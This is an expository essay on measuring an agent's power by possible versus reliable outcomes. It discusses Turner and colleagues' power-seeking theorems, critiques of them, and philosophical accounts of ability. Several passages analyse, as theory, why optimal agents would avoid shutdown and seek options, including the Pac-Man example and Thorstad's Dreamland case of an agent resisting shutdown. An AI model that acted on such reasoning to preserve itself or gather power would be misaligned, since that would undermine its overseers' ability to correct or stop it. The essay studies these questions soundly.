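# Possible versus reliable outcomes as measures of an agent's power

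## The setting and five test cases

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot, a company or a computer program. Researchers in information theory, artificial intelligence and philosophy have tried to measure an agent's power, which is roughly how much it can bring about from its current situation. The simplest measure is the number of states (situations) the agent could end up in. This works well when each action has one fixed result. When results depend on chance, it is unclear how much power to assign to an agent that could end up in any of a million states but cannot steer towards any of them.

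Suppose Ann and Bob each get one ball from a tub of a million numbered balls. Ann chooses hers, while Bob pulls a lever and a machine hands him one at random. Either could end up with any of the million balls, so they are equal by a count of possible outcomes, even though only Ann controls which ball she gets. It is harder to compare agents who fall between these two, such as those who can steer a little, or who can steer towards a group of outcomes but not towards any one outcome in the group.

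### States, actions and policies

Most measures of power fit one model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier events.

Textbook versions of the model also attach a reward to each state. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) leave the rewards out and call the result a rewardless Markov decision process. They do this because they define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals", which requires considering many possible reward functions over the same states and actions. Their example is money, which gives power because it helps with many goals.

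In a small example, a delivery robot is in a corridor with a wet floor. It has two actions, "forward" and "wait". Going forward takes it into the kitchen with probability 0.80, leaves it spinning its wheels in the corridor with probability 0.19, and sends it sliding into the stairwell with probability 0.01. The trip ends when the robot reaches the kitchen or the stairwell. Waiting leaves the robot where it is.

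A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. "Always go forward in the corridor" is one policy and "always wait" is another. A state is possibly reachable if at least one policy reaches it with any probability above zero. Turner and colleagues use the same test to define the states an agent can reach after a given action. The kitchen and the stairwell are equivalent by this test.

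The best attainment probability tells them apart. For a target outcome *g* and a starting state *s*, it is the highest probability of reaching *g* that any policy π offers:

$$\max_{\pi} P(\text{reach } g \mid s, \pi)$$

The robot's best policy for reaching the kitchen is to keep going forward. Each attempt either ends the trip or changes nothing, so the robot eventually reaches the kitchen with probability 0.80 / 0.81, or about 98.8%. The same policy is also best for reaching the stairwell, and it succeeds about 1.2% of the time. Both states are possibly reachable, but the robot can reliably reach only the kitchen.

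Because the definition takes the maximum over all policies, it includes policies that the agent has no way to find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery in which some policy picks the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a buyer has the power to win. How far the example applies here depends on when the organisers draw the number. If they draw it before tickets go on sale, one ticket is certain to win, so the best attainment probability is 1 even though no buyer knows which ticket it is. If they draw it after sales close, every ticket has the same tiny chance of winning, and the best attainment probability equals that chance. The second kind of chance, in which the outcome is undetermined when the agent acts, is the one that matters for the test cases below.

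An agent's policy may also choose actions at random, for example by tossing a coin to pick between two buttons. Randomizing never raises the best attainment probability, because a mixture of policies has the average of their probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the highest of them.

### Bits and entropy

Some measures of power are expressed in bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon 1948), the paper that founded information theory, measures the information in a choice among equally likely messages by the logarithm of the number of messages. Logarithms make quantities add up in the way people expect. For example, two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, and adding a relay (an on-off switch) to a group doubles the number of states the group can be in, which adds exactly 1 to the base-2 logarithm. With base 2 the unit is the bit, a word that Shannon credits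 to J. W. Tukey. A teletype with 32 symbols conveys five bits per symbol, since 2^5 = 32, and a free choice among Ann's million balls comes to about 20 bits.

Entropy extends this to outcomes that are not equally likely. For a random quantity *X* whose values *x* have probabilities *p(x)*, it is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes entropy as the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it, or the average surprise on observing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely surprising. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

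The measures also use conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. It can be the uncertainty about the outcome given which button the agent pressed, or about which button the agent pressed given the outcome.

### The five cases

In each test case, the agent takes one action and one outcome follows. The outcomes are always A, B, C and D. Because there is only one step, the cases don't involve delay or repeated attempts.

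- **Four sure buttons.** Button 1 gives A, button 2 gives B, button 3 gives C and button 4 gives D, always.
- **Random draw.** There is one action, and it gives A, B, C or D with probability 0.25 each. This is Bob's lever with four balls in the tub.
- **Noisy buttons.** Each of the four buttons gives its own outcome with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 falls evenly on the other three outcomes, so each of them has a chance of 1 in 30.
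- **Two coin tosses.** There are two buttons. The left one gives A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the right one gives C or D with probability 0.5 each.
- **Overlapping buttons.** The outcomes sit in a circle, and each of four buttons gives its own outcome or the next one round, with probability 0.5 each. Button 1 gives A or B, button 2 gives B or C, button 3 gives C or D, and button 4 gives D or A.

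Three of these cases are small versions of standard examples from the theory of noisy communication, such as those in the University of Verona's lecture slides *Channel Capacity*. The two coin tosses correspond to a noisy channel with non-overlapping outputs, and the overlapping buttons to the "noisy typewriter", on which each key prints either its own letter or the next letter of the alphabet. The noisy buttons are a symmetric channel, meaning that the probabilities for any button are a reshuffling of those for any other, and the same is true of the outcomes.

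In all five cases, each of the four outcomes A, B, C and D has a probability above zero under at least one action. Counting the outcomes the agent could possibly bring about therefore gives four in every case, whether the agent always gets the outcome it picks or has no control over the outcome.

### Spread and overlap

The five cases differ in spread and overlap, which are easy to confuse. Spread means that one action, such as pressing a button, can produce several outcomes. Overlap means that different actions can produce the same outcome, so the outcome does not show which button the agent pressed.

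The two cases differ in how well a friend in the next room, who sees the outcome but not the buttons, can work out what the agent did. With the two coin tosses, the friend is always right, because A or B means left and C or D means right. This holds even though an agent that chose left could not have predicted whether A or B would come up. With the overlapping buttons, the agent faces the same uncertainty before the outcome appears, one fair coin toss, but a friend who sees B cannot tell whether the agent pressed button 1 or button 2.

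The table gives spread and overlap in bits. Spread is the uncertainty about the outcome when the action is known. Overlap is the uncertainty about the action when the outcome is known, for an agent that uses each of its actions equally often.

| Case | Actions | Best attainment probability of each outcome | Spread (bits) | Overlap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
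| Random draw | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Noisy buttons | 4 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Two coin tosses | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping buttons | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.63 for the noisy buttons comes from the entropy formula. The likely outcome contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), about 0.14, and the three unlikely ones together contribute 0.1 × log₂ 30, about 0.49. Spread and overlap are equal for the noisy buttons and for the overlapping buttons because those cases have as many actions as outcomes and every outcome comes up equally often. The two coin tosses, with two buttons for four outcomes, are included because they have spread without overlap.

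The closest published parallel is Hoel's (2025) *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which argues that the many proposed measures of causal strength are all built from two terms. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when another possible cause replaces that cause. Hoel applies these terms to a system that moves from state to state, but they also apply here if buttons are treated as causes and outcomes as effects. Sufficiency falls when a button's probability is spread over several outcomes, and necessity falls when other buttons can produce the same outcome. For button 1 and outcome A, the noisy buttons give a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of about 0.97, since each other button gives A one time in thirty. For the left button of the two coin tosses, the figures are 0.5 and 1. For the overlapping buttons, they are 0.5 and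 about 0.83, because button 4 also gives A half the time.

Hoel also uses a broader term, degeneracy, which depends on how unevenly the outcomes come up overall. It resembles overlap, and *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) illustrates it with two states that both lead to the same next state, so that the present state alone does not reveal which came before. But an agent that uses its actions equally often gets A, B, C and D equally often in all five cases, so the degeneracy is zero in all five, even where the buttons overlap. This is because all the overlap in the test cases comes from noise, and *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) describes degeneracy as convergence "not due to noise". *Engineering Emergence* (2025) likewise puts degeneracy at zero when transitions are completely random.

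Overlap without noise does an agent no harm. If someone adds a fifth sure button that also gives A, one can no longer tell from A which button the agent pressed, but the agent can still have any outcome it wants. Salge and colleagues describe a procedure for simplifying an agent's options. In a world without chance, it keeps just one of several action sequences that lead to the same end state. The size of the overlap also depends on how one lists the actions. If four levers that all do the same thing replace the single lever of the random draw, the overlap rises from 0 to 2 bits, though the agent's situation is unchanged. Spread and overlap both make the link between action and outcome unreliable, but that does not mean a measure of power should penalise them equally, or penalise overlap at all.

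Some of the cases can be compared without a measure if we assume that agents may toss their own coins and that an agent who can do everything another can do has at least as much power. The agent with four sure buttons can imitate each of the other four agents by randomising before it presses. Every agent can imitate the random draw by choosing among its buttons at random. The agent with the overlapping buttons can reproduce the two coin tosses by ignoring buttons 2 and 4, so it has at least as much power as the agent with the two coin tosses. The lecture slides use the same method on the noisy typewriter, where a sender who uses only every other letter can communicate without error.

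The noisy buttons have no definite place in this order. An agent with these buttons gets the outcome it picks nine times in ten, which is impossible with the two coin tosses or the overlapping buttons. But it can never completely rule out C and D, while an agent in either of those other cases can do so with one press. Imitation doesn't determine whether it is worth more to get one chosen outcome nearly always or to exclude two outcomes for certain.

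## Counting every outcome that can possibly be reached

Counting the outcomes an agent can possibly reach does not distinguish the five test cases, but it takes little computation, is exactly right in a world without chance, and is the only measure that answers some questions about an agent. The best-known theorems on why agents with many different goals would seek power also seem at first to support counting.

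### What the count requires

Counting the possibly reachable states requires only a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow wherever some action has any chance of leading from one state to another. A computer starts at the agent's present state, follows every arrow, and marks each dot it reaches. It needs to check each arrow only once, so the method stays quick on large graphs.

Counting every reachable outcome doesn't require probabilities. In the delivery robot's graph, arrows run from the corridor to the kitchen, to the stairwell and back to the corridor. An engineer can see that the wheels sometimes slide long before she can tell whether they slide on one trip in a hundred or one in ten thousand. That rate changes whenever someone mops the floor, but the graph stays the same. Any measure that uses the probabilities inherits the errors in them.

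The graph still has to be right, and drawing it takes judgement. If the engineer includes an arrow for every freak event that physics allows, nearly every state becomes reachable from nearly every other, and the count is nearly the same for every agent. So in practice someone decides which events are too unlikely to include, which amounts to setting a probability threshold.

This problem disappears in a deterministic world, where each action has one fixed result. Any policy that can reach a state is certain to reach it, so the best attainment probability is 1 for every reachable state and 0 for every other. Empowerment, the information measure, also reduces to counting, since it is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about. So any problem with counting must come from chance or from how we divide the world into states.

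### Could it ever get there?

For some questions, possibility is the right test even when chance is involved. Suppose the engineer has to certify that the robot will never fall down the stairs. The robot has about a 1.2% chance of ending up in the stairwell on each trip, so a measure that rewards reliability would give the stairwell almost no weight. But over a hundred trips, the chance of at least one fall is about 71%. To certify the robot, the engineer needs to know whether the stairwell is among the outcomes it can possibly reach.

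If the stairwell is not on the list of reachable outcomes, no policy can take the robot there, however clever or lucky. The engineer can rely on this guarantee without knowing what the robot is trying to do or how well it plans. The guarantee also holds after retraining, which changes the robot's policy but not the graph of possible transitions.

This is a good argument for keeping the list of reachable outcomes, but a weaker one for treating the list's length as a measure of power. A robot that can reach a hundred harmless rooms and no stairwell is safer than one that can reach only the kitchen and the stairwell, even though its list is longer. The certificate also concerns what might happen to the robot as much as what the robot can bring about.

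### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Turner and colleagues give stronger support for counting as a measure of power. They ask which way an agent will go if we know its world but not its goal, and prove that, under certain conditions, optimal policies for most reward functions go toward the part of that world with more options. If that holds widely, the number of options open to an agent is some indication of how useful its position is, whatever its goal.

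The theorems use REACH(*s*, *a*), the set of states possibly reachable after action *a* in state *s*, only to check that the agent cannot enter the regions behind two actions without taking one of those actions. The size comparisons use sets of distributions over states instead.

Following a policy π from a state *s* gives a visit distribution, which records how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state, with later steps counting for less:

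$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

Here γ is the discount rate, a number below 1, and **e** is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time *t* and a 0 for every other state. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's entry in the visit distribution times its reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value for every agent, so it makes sense to treat a distribution, and not a state, as one option.

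For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, γ goes to 1 and early steps stop mattering. The visit distribution, suitably scaled, becomes a recurrent state distribution, the share of its time the agent can expect to spend in each state over an endless run:

$$\text{RSD}(s) = \left\{ \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\, \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) \;:\; \pi \text{ a policy} \right\}$$

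Turner and colleagues' running example has a start state with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a left-hand room with two states, only one of which the agent can stay in. The third leads to a right-hand room with two states, and the agent can stay in either. This gives six recurrent distributions. One is permanent shutdown, two are in the left room (staying put or alternating between the two states), and three are in the right room (staying in one state, staying in the other, or alternating).

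Alternating between the two states in the right room is never strictly best, because staying in the better one is at least as good. In the left room, alternating can be strictly best, because it is the only way to keep returning to the state where the agent cannot stay. Each room therefore has two options that could be uniquely best for some goal. The right room is still larger in the sense the theorem needs, because swapping the labels of the left and right states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right, with one useful option left over.

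In a smaller world, the agent can go left to state A or right to a junction where it chooses between B and C. It stays in whichever state it reaches. The rewards 10, 8 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Going left is best in the two where A has the 10, and going right is best in the other four.

We can show without counting that at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. Whenever left is best, swapping A's reward with B's makes right best, and different arrangements remain different after the swap. This works for any three numbers and needs no assumption about which goals are likely.

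Turner and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 6.13, which compares two sets, *D* and *D*′, of recurrent distributions available from a state. *D* contains a copy of *D*′ if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every member of *D*′ into a member of *D*. Suppose *D* contains such a copy, and the remaining distributions that could be strictly best involve none of the states that occur in *D* or *D*′. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make *D* optimal and *D*′ not as make *D*′ optimal and *D* not. If *D* also has a distribution outside the copy that could be strictly best, the same claim with *D* and *D*′ exchanged is false.

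With a thousand end states on the right and one on the left, going left is best in only one arrangement of rewards in 1,001, because its single end state has to get the highest reward. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man without its usual scoring. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of recurrent distributions, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

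The condition about the remaining distributions is easy to overlook. Turner and colleagues give a case in which one action leads to a place from which three end states can be reached, and another leads directly to a place from which only two of those three can be reached. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent that prefers either of the two shared end states does better to take the direct route. The action with more reachable end states is optimal more often when the two sets don't overlap, as when the other action leads only to death.

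In a deterministic world where the agent can stay in any state it reaches, the theorem directly supports counting reachable states. Each reachable state gives one recurrent distribution, in which the agent spends all its time in that state, and no mixture of these distributions is strictly better than the best single one. The number of options therefore equals the number of reachable states.

### A coin toss in place of a choice

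Without the junction, left still gives A for sure, but a fair coin, not the agent, decides whether right gives B or C. The raw count is unchanged because two states are still possibly reachable on the right and one on the left, and REACH is also unchanged.

If we write each option as the share of time spent in A, B and C, left is (1, 0, 0) and right is (0, ½, ½). The right side includes two states but offers only one distribution over them. No relabelling of the states turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, ½, ½), so neither side contains a copy of the other and the theorem does not apply.

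The conclusion fails here along with the premise. With the rewards 10, 8 and 0 again, the coin toss is worth the average of B and C. Left is best when A has the 10, and also when A has the 8, because the toss is then worth only 5. So four of the six arrangements favour left. With the rewards 10, 2 and 0, right is best when A has the 2, because the toss is then worth 5, and also when A has the 0. So four of the six favour right. The theorem would need the same action to be favoured in most arrangements for every set of rewards, and neither action is.

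Averaging over reward functions leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the three rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. A is then equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three. Right is optimal when A is worst but not when A is best. When A is in the middle, right is optimal if A lies below the midpoint of the other two. If the distribution is symmetric, such as the uniform or normal, this happens in half of those cases, so right is optimal with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

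The probability of one half depends on the reward distribution being symmetric. Under an exponential distribution, which has many small rewards and a few large ones, the middle of the three rewards falls below the midpoint of the other two with probability 2/3, and right is optimal with probability 5/9. For any continuous distribution, the probability that right is optimal lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If the junction is restored, so that the agent chooses instead of the coin, right is optimal unless A is the best of the three, which gives 2/3 for every continuous distribution. Right is therefore never more likely to be optimal with the coin toss than with the choice. When rewards are symmetric and we don't know the agent's goal, the second state reachable through the coin toss doesn't make right any more likely to be optimal.

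### Unequal chances

Randomness alone does not invalidate the theorem. Suppose left leads to one fair coin toss between two states, and right leads to a junction where the agent picks one of two fair coin tosses, each between two further states. Every option then gives two states a probability of one half each, so the right side contains a copy of the left, and right is optimal two thirds of the time.

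But if the coins on the right are loaded slightly, so that they come up 51 to 49, the theorem no longer applies, because 0.51 and 0.49 are not a rearrangement of 0.5 and 0.5. The agent's situation has hardly changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" in the environment can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

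A critic made a stronger version of this objection in online discussion of the paper. He imagined a Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. The ghosts' positions are part of the state, so a player who stays alive can never be sure of ending in any particular state. Death puts the player in one known state for good, so its distribution assigns probability 1 to a single state. No distribution available to a living player does this, so the set of distributions for staying alive contains no copy of the set for dying, however many thousands of states it covers. He noted that in the ordinary game the ghosts move at random only in the mode in which they cannot kill, and that the paper's conclusion about Pac-Man depends on this feature.

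His other example was an action that causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, in a world where no action on the other side involves that probability, so no relabelling can match the two sides. He concluded that the theorems almost never apply in stochastic environments, and that summaries such as "agents tend to go where there are more options" misdescribe the theorems.

Turner replied that the theorems should nearly hold in environments that nearly have the required symmetries. He had sketched this argument for imperfect symmetry in general. If rewards are uniformly distributed, a slight change in the available distributions should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. An action that is overwhelmingly likely to be optimal under exact symmetry should therefore remain so when the symmetry is slightly off.

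A simple calculation supports him when the noise is small. Suppose each button at the junction between B and C misfires with probability *q*, delivering the other outcome instead. With uniform rewards, right is then optimal with probability 2/3 − *q*/3. If one press in a hundred misfires, that probability is 66.3%, compared with 66.7% for perfect buttons, even though the theorem strictly does not apply when buttons misfire.

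The claim about every reward function, however, no longer holds. With the same 1% misfire rate and rewards of 10, 9.95 and 0, the buttons deliver at most 9.9 when A has the 9.95, so left wins in that case, and four of the six arrangements favour left. Such reward functions are rare when the noise is small but become more common as it grows. At *q* = 1/2 the buttons are equivalent to the coin toss, and the figure falls to one half.

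So the reply works when the agent has nearly as much control as it would in a deterministic world. It probably works for the ghosts, because a living player facing a random ghost can still choose among a great many distributions, and it would be surprising if immediate death were optimal for more than a small share of reward functions. But the reply does not defend the raw count, which is the same whether the agent chooses between two outcomes or a coin toss decides, even though the agent has much less control in the second case.

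### What counts as one outcome

Philosophers examining these theorems have mostly focused on other weaknesses. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the model as one where each action leads to one definite next state, so his objections apply even without chance. The objection that matters most for counting outcomes is the Dreamland problem.

Suppose the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going into Dreamland.

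Thorstad sees two possible responses and a problem with each. The first is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer predicts behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is one state rather than many proves little. The second is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers can deal with an agent that resists shutdown by building it a Dreamland.

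Turner takes up a related worry in *MDPs are not subjective*, that a modeller could count death by the red ghost as five googolplex secretly different terminal states instead of one. He denies that a modeller is free to draw the states that way. This may well answer someone who merely redescribes the same world, but it does not answer Thorstad, whose extra states are real ones that somebody builds.

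It can be hard to rule out changes in the count that come only from redescribing the states. One critic pointed out that a state can include a log of the agent's past actions, which turns any graph into a branching tree. A prisoner whose cell has two buttons that do nothing can press them ten times in 1,024 different sequences, which makes 1,024 reachable states if the log is part of the state, and one if it is not. The graph alone does not determine which differences between states are worth counting.

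The count may also not reflect the goals agents actually have. "Most" in the theorem means most rearrangements of a reward function, each weighted equally, and Turner and colleagues say that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding whether to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would rank another option above helping her, but that is no reason to expect a decent person not to help.

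Turner came to think these results matter less than he had hoped. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, his post presenting them, which describes the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He argued that reward usually serves to adjust a system during training and is not the system's goal, and that real policies aren't optimal. These objections don't affect the mathematics, but they weaken the step from "most reward functions" to "most agents", which we need if we are to use counting to judge how useful a position is to agents we have not met.

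### The raw count on the test cases

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left-hand door always leads to a fifth outcome, E, and the right-hand door has one of the five test cases behind it. Rewards for the outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. How often is the right-hand door optimal?

| Behind the right-hand door | Outcomes possibly reachable | Distributions to choose from | Chance that right is optimal |
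|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Noisy buttons | 4 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Overlapping buttons | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Two coin tosses | 4 | 2 | 0.62 (37/60) |
| Random draw | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

With uniform rewards, the chance that E is worth less than *v* is *v* itself, so the last column is the average value of the best button on the right. The best of four independent rewards averages 4/5, and a random draw averages 1/2. A noisy button delivers 26/30 of its own outcome's reward plus 1/30 of the sum of all four, so the best one averages 0.76. The overlapping buttons cover every pairing of A or C with B or D, so the best one pairs the better of A and C with the better of B and D, and averages 2/3. Each of the two coin tosses is worth the midpoint of its two rewards, and the larger midpoint averages 37/60. Turner and colleagues' own measure, POWER, is based on the same idea of averaging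 the best attainable value.

The raw count is most misleading for the random draw. An agent that could reach any of four outcomes but has no control over which one occurs scores four, while an agent with one sure outcome scores one, even though the first agent has no more power than the second. Counting the distributions over outcomes that an agent can choose fixes this, because the random draw offers only one distribution.

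The raw count works fairly well for the noisy buttons. The chance that right is optimal is 0.76, close to the 0.80 for the sure buttons, so an agent that treated the four nearly reliable buttons as reliable would make only a small error. Suppose the buttons then wear out, so that each gives its own outcome with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.23. The chance that right is optimal drops to 0.52, but both counts stay the same, because the agent can still possibly reach four outcomes and still has four different distributions to choose from.

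This matters for the claim that agents tend to keep their options open. Thorstad, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, notes that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain. An agent that lets the reliability of its buttons fall from 0.9 to 0.3 has still preserved every option by the raw count.

No single ranking of the five cases holds for every goal an agent might have. The noisy buttons are better for an agent that wants only A, while the two coin tosses are better for one that wants only to avoid C and D. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which formalises power-seeking in decision theory, concludes that options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about the agent's final goals.

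The same work finds the idea of convergence on power more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The four sure buttons are a small-scale example of such power, since an agent that has them can imitate any of the other four.

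## Ability and luck in philosophy

Measuring an agent's power by counting the outcomes it might reach assumes that the agent can do whatever might happen when it acts. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny argued against a general form of this assumption in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) and "Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities" (1976). He rejected the view that "can", in a sentence such as "she can swim", expresses a kind of possibility.

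Logicians write ◇A for "it is possible that A". The formula is true if A holds in at least one accessible situation. Which situations are accessible depends on the kind of possibility. Physical possibility, for example, makes every situation that obeys the laws of nature accessible. On the view Kenny attacked, an agent can do A if the agent does A in at least one situation of some suitable kind. The raw count similarly includes a state if at least one policy has any chance of reaching it.

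### The darts player and the pack of cards

A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and be unable to do it again. Kenny's verdict is that the player hit the bull without having the ability to hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) identifies the principle that this case breaks, which is that agents can do whatever they in fact do:

$$A \to \Diamond A$$

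*Week 1* (Mandelkern 2024), a set of notes for a university seminar on ability, quotes other examples from Kenny at length. Pope Pius XII gave speeches in English that he had learned by heart, though he could not speak English in the normal sense. Kenny guessed at the spelling of "seize" and got it right half the time. But he allowed that one success is sometimes enough to show ability. A man who pushes his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope over Niagara Falls shows that he can do it, because nobody does that by luck.

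The darts case alone does not refute the view that ability is a kind of possibility. The principle it breaks belongs to a system of logic called T, and there is a weaker system, K, that does without it. Kenny's card example is harder to escape. Given a pack of cards, he can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red one on request, and he can't pick out a black one on request either. The principle that fails here is

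$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \to (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B)$$

K includes this principle. To see why, suppose that in some accessible situation he draws a card that is red or black. The card is one colour or the other in that situation, so there is an accessible situation in which he draws red or one in which he draws black. This holds whichever situations we call accessible.

The random draw is Kenny's card example with a four-card pack. The raw count gives the draw a score of four because this measure counts every outcome that might come up as one the agent can bring about.

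*Does Success Entail Ability?* gives an example similar to Bob and his million balls. Boylan imagines that he plays darts badly, often hitting the bottom half of the board when he aims for the top, but never misses the board. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, he knows that he will hit at least one of them. If success were proof of ability, there would be a particular region that he can hit on this throw, which is hard to believe of such a poor player.

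Kenny also denied that an agent can bring about what will be so anyway. The President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not that Moscow is either destroyed or not. By the same reasoning, the agent with the lever doesn't even bring it about that one of A, B, C and D comes up, because nothing the agent could do would prevent it. Mandelkern accepts this argument for "can bring it about that" but doubts that it extends to plain "can". His doubt matters less here because power is about bringing things about.

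Boylan also gives the best reasons for thinking that success proves ability. Once a terrible player has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will". Boylan still rejects the principle because of the dartboard case. On his account, a claim that someone can do something is neither true nor false while the person's options leave the result open. A measure of power describes an agent's situation before it acts, when the results of a random draw are still open. Admitting after a lucky hit that the player was able to make it therefore gives little support to a raw count of possible outcomes.

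### An action that guarantees the result

One reply to Kenny keeps possible situations but groups them by action. In Brown (1988), in *On the logic of ability*, being able to do something means having an action open to one that would ensure the result. Each action corresponds to a set of situations, namely all those that might follow from it, and the agent can bring about A if A holds throughout at least one of these sets:

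$$\text{can}(A) \iff \text{for some action } a,\ A \text{ holds in every situation that might follow } a$$

Requiring that an agent be able to ensure an outcome deals with both of Kenny's cases. The darts player hit the bull, but no throw of his would have ensured it. Drawing a card ensures that the card is red or black, but it doesn't ensure that it is red or that it is black. This assumes the result isn't settled before the draw, as in the lottery drawn after ticket sales close.

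In the five test cases, Brown's condition amounts to a best attainment probability of 1. Only the agent with four sure buttons can guarantee a single outcome, but some of the others can guarantee that the outcome falls within a group. The agent with two coin tosses can ensure A-or-B or C-or-D, while the agent with overlapping buttons can ensure A-or-B, B-or-C, C-or-D or D-or-A. Every single outcome has a best attainment probability of 0.5 in both cases, so the extra power of the overlapping buttons appears only when we consider groups of outcomes.

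Requiring a guarantee is too strict, because people have abilities that sometimes fail. A good golfer who misses an easy putt could presumably have made it. In *Week 2*, a second set of notes from the same seminar, Mandelkern (2024) adds that Brown's account gets "can't" wrong. A pretty good darts player has no throw that rules out a miss, so Brown's account implies that she can't hit the bull, which most of us would hesitate to say. Likewise, someone who wins if the next card is a club wouldn't say "I can't win". Mandelkern suggests that we use "can" to claim something like reliable success and "can't" to claim something like reliable failure, which leaves many cases in between.

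Any of the noisy buttons might give any outcome, so the agent can guarantee only that one of the four outcomes will occur, which the lever also guarantees. Brown's account therefore ranks an agent that gets its chosen outcome nine times in ten no higher than one that has no choice at all. Brown describes success as "reliable", which may leave room for a weaker requirement, such as a numerical cut-off. But Mandelkern points out that ignoring the misses doesn't work when there is a substantial chance of missing.

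### Ability as a matter of degree

Mele (2003) distinguishes three levels of ability in *Agents' Abilities*. In the simple sense, agents are able to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The ability to do something intentionally requires some control over the result. The third is a more reliable ability, the kind associated with promising. Ann can promise to come back with ball 7, but Bob can't, although if the machine hands it to him, he was able to get it in the simple sense. The raw count in effect counts what agents might turn out to have had the simple ability to do.

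Philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be a gradient between simple and intentional abilities. Jaster's book *Agents' Abilities* (2020) builds such a gradient into the definition of ability. On a simplified version of her "success view", an agent has the ability to do A if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. For an agent who wants A, the proportion is 0.9 with the noisy buttons, 0.5 in either case with coin-like buttons, and 0.25 in the random draw. It is also 0.5 for Kenny's spelling of "seize".

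An agent's rate of success in situations where it intends the result fits the golfer, the darts player and the noisy buttons much better than a guarantee does. It handles luck less well. Suppose Bob intends to get a ball numbered 900,000 or lower. He succeeds nine times in ten, as often as the agent with the noisy buttons, but he would get a low ball just as often if he intended to get a high one. The success rate is the same for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish Bob's luck from the other agent's control. One could answer that Bob merely hopes for a low ball rather than intending to get one, but then the definition of intention has to specify what counts as control.

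Philosophers have not settled how to measure this kind of unreliability. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, calls it fallibility, meaning how liable an ability is to fail, and writes that we lack an adequate account of what it consists in. For Bob, at least, the missing information is how often he would get a low ball if he weren't trying to.

### Power as a difference in probability

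Social scientists defined power in terms of probability and included this comparison. The sociologist Max Weber, as Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes him, called power the chance of realising one's own will even against resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl started from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, turns this into a number. If *p*₁ is the probability that B does something when A takes a certain action, and *p*₂ is the probability that B does it when A doesn't, then A's power is

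$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who commands all the cars to drive on the right. Every driver does, but they would have done so anyway, so the man has no power over them.

We can apply the measure to the random draw by replacing B's behaviour with an outcome. If pulling the lever is the agent's only action, there is no alternative to compare it with, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.25 for every outcome, and the agent has no power over any of them. By the same calculation, Bob has no power over whether his ball has a low number.

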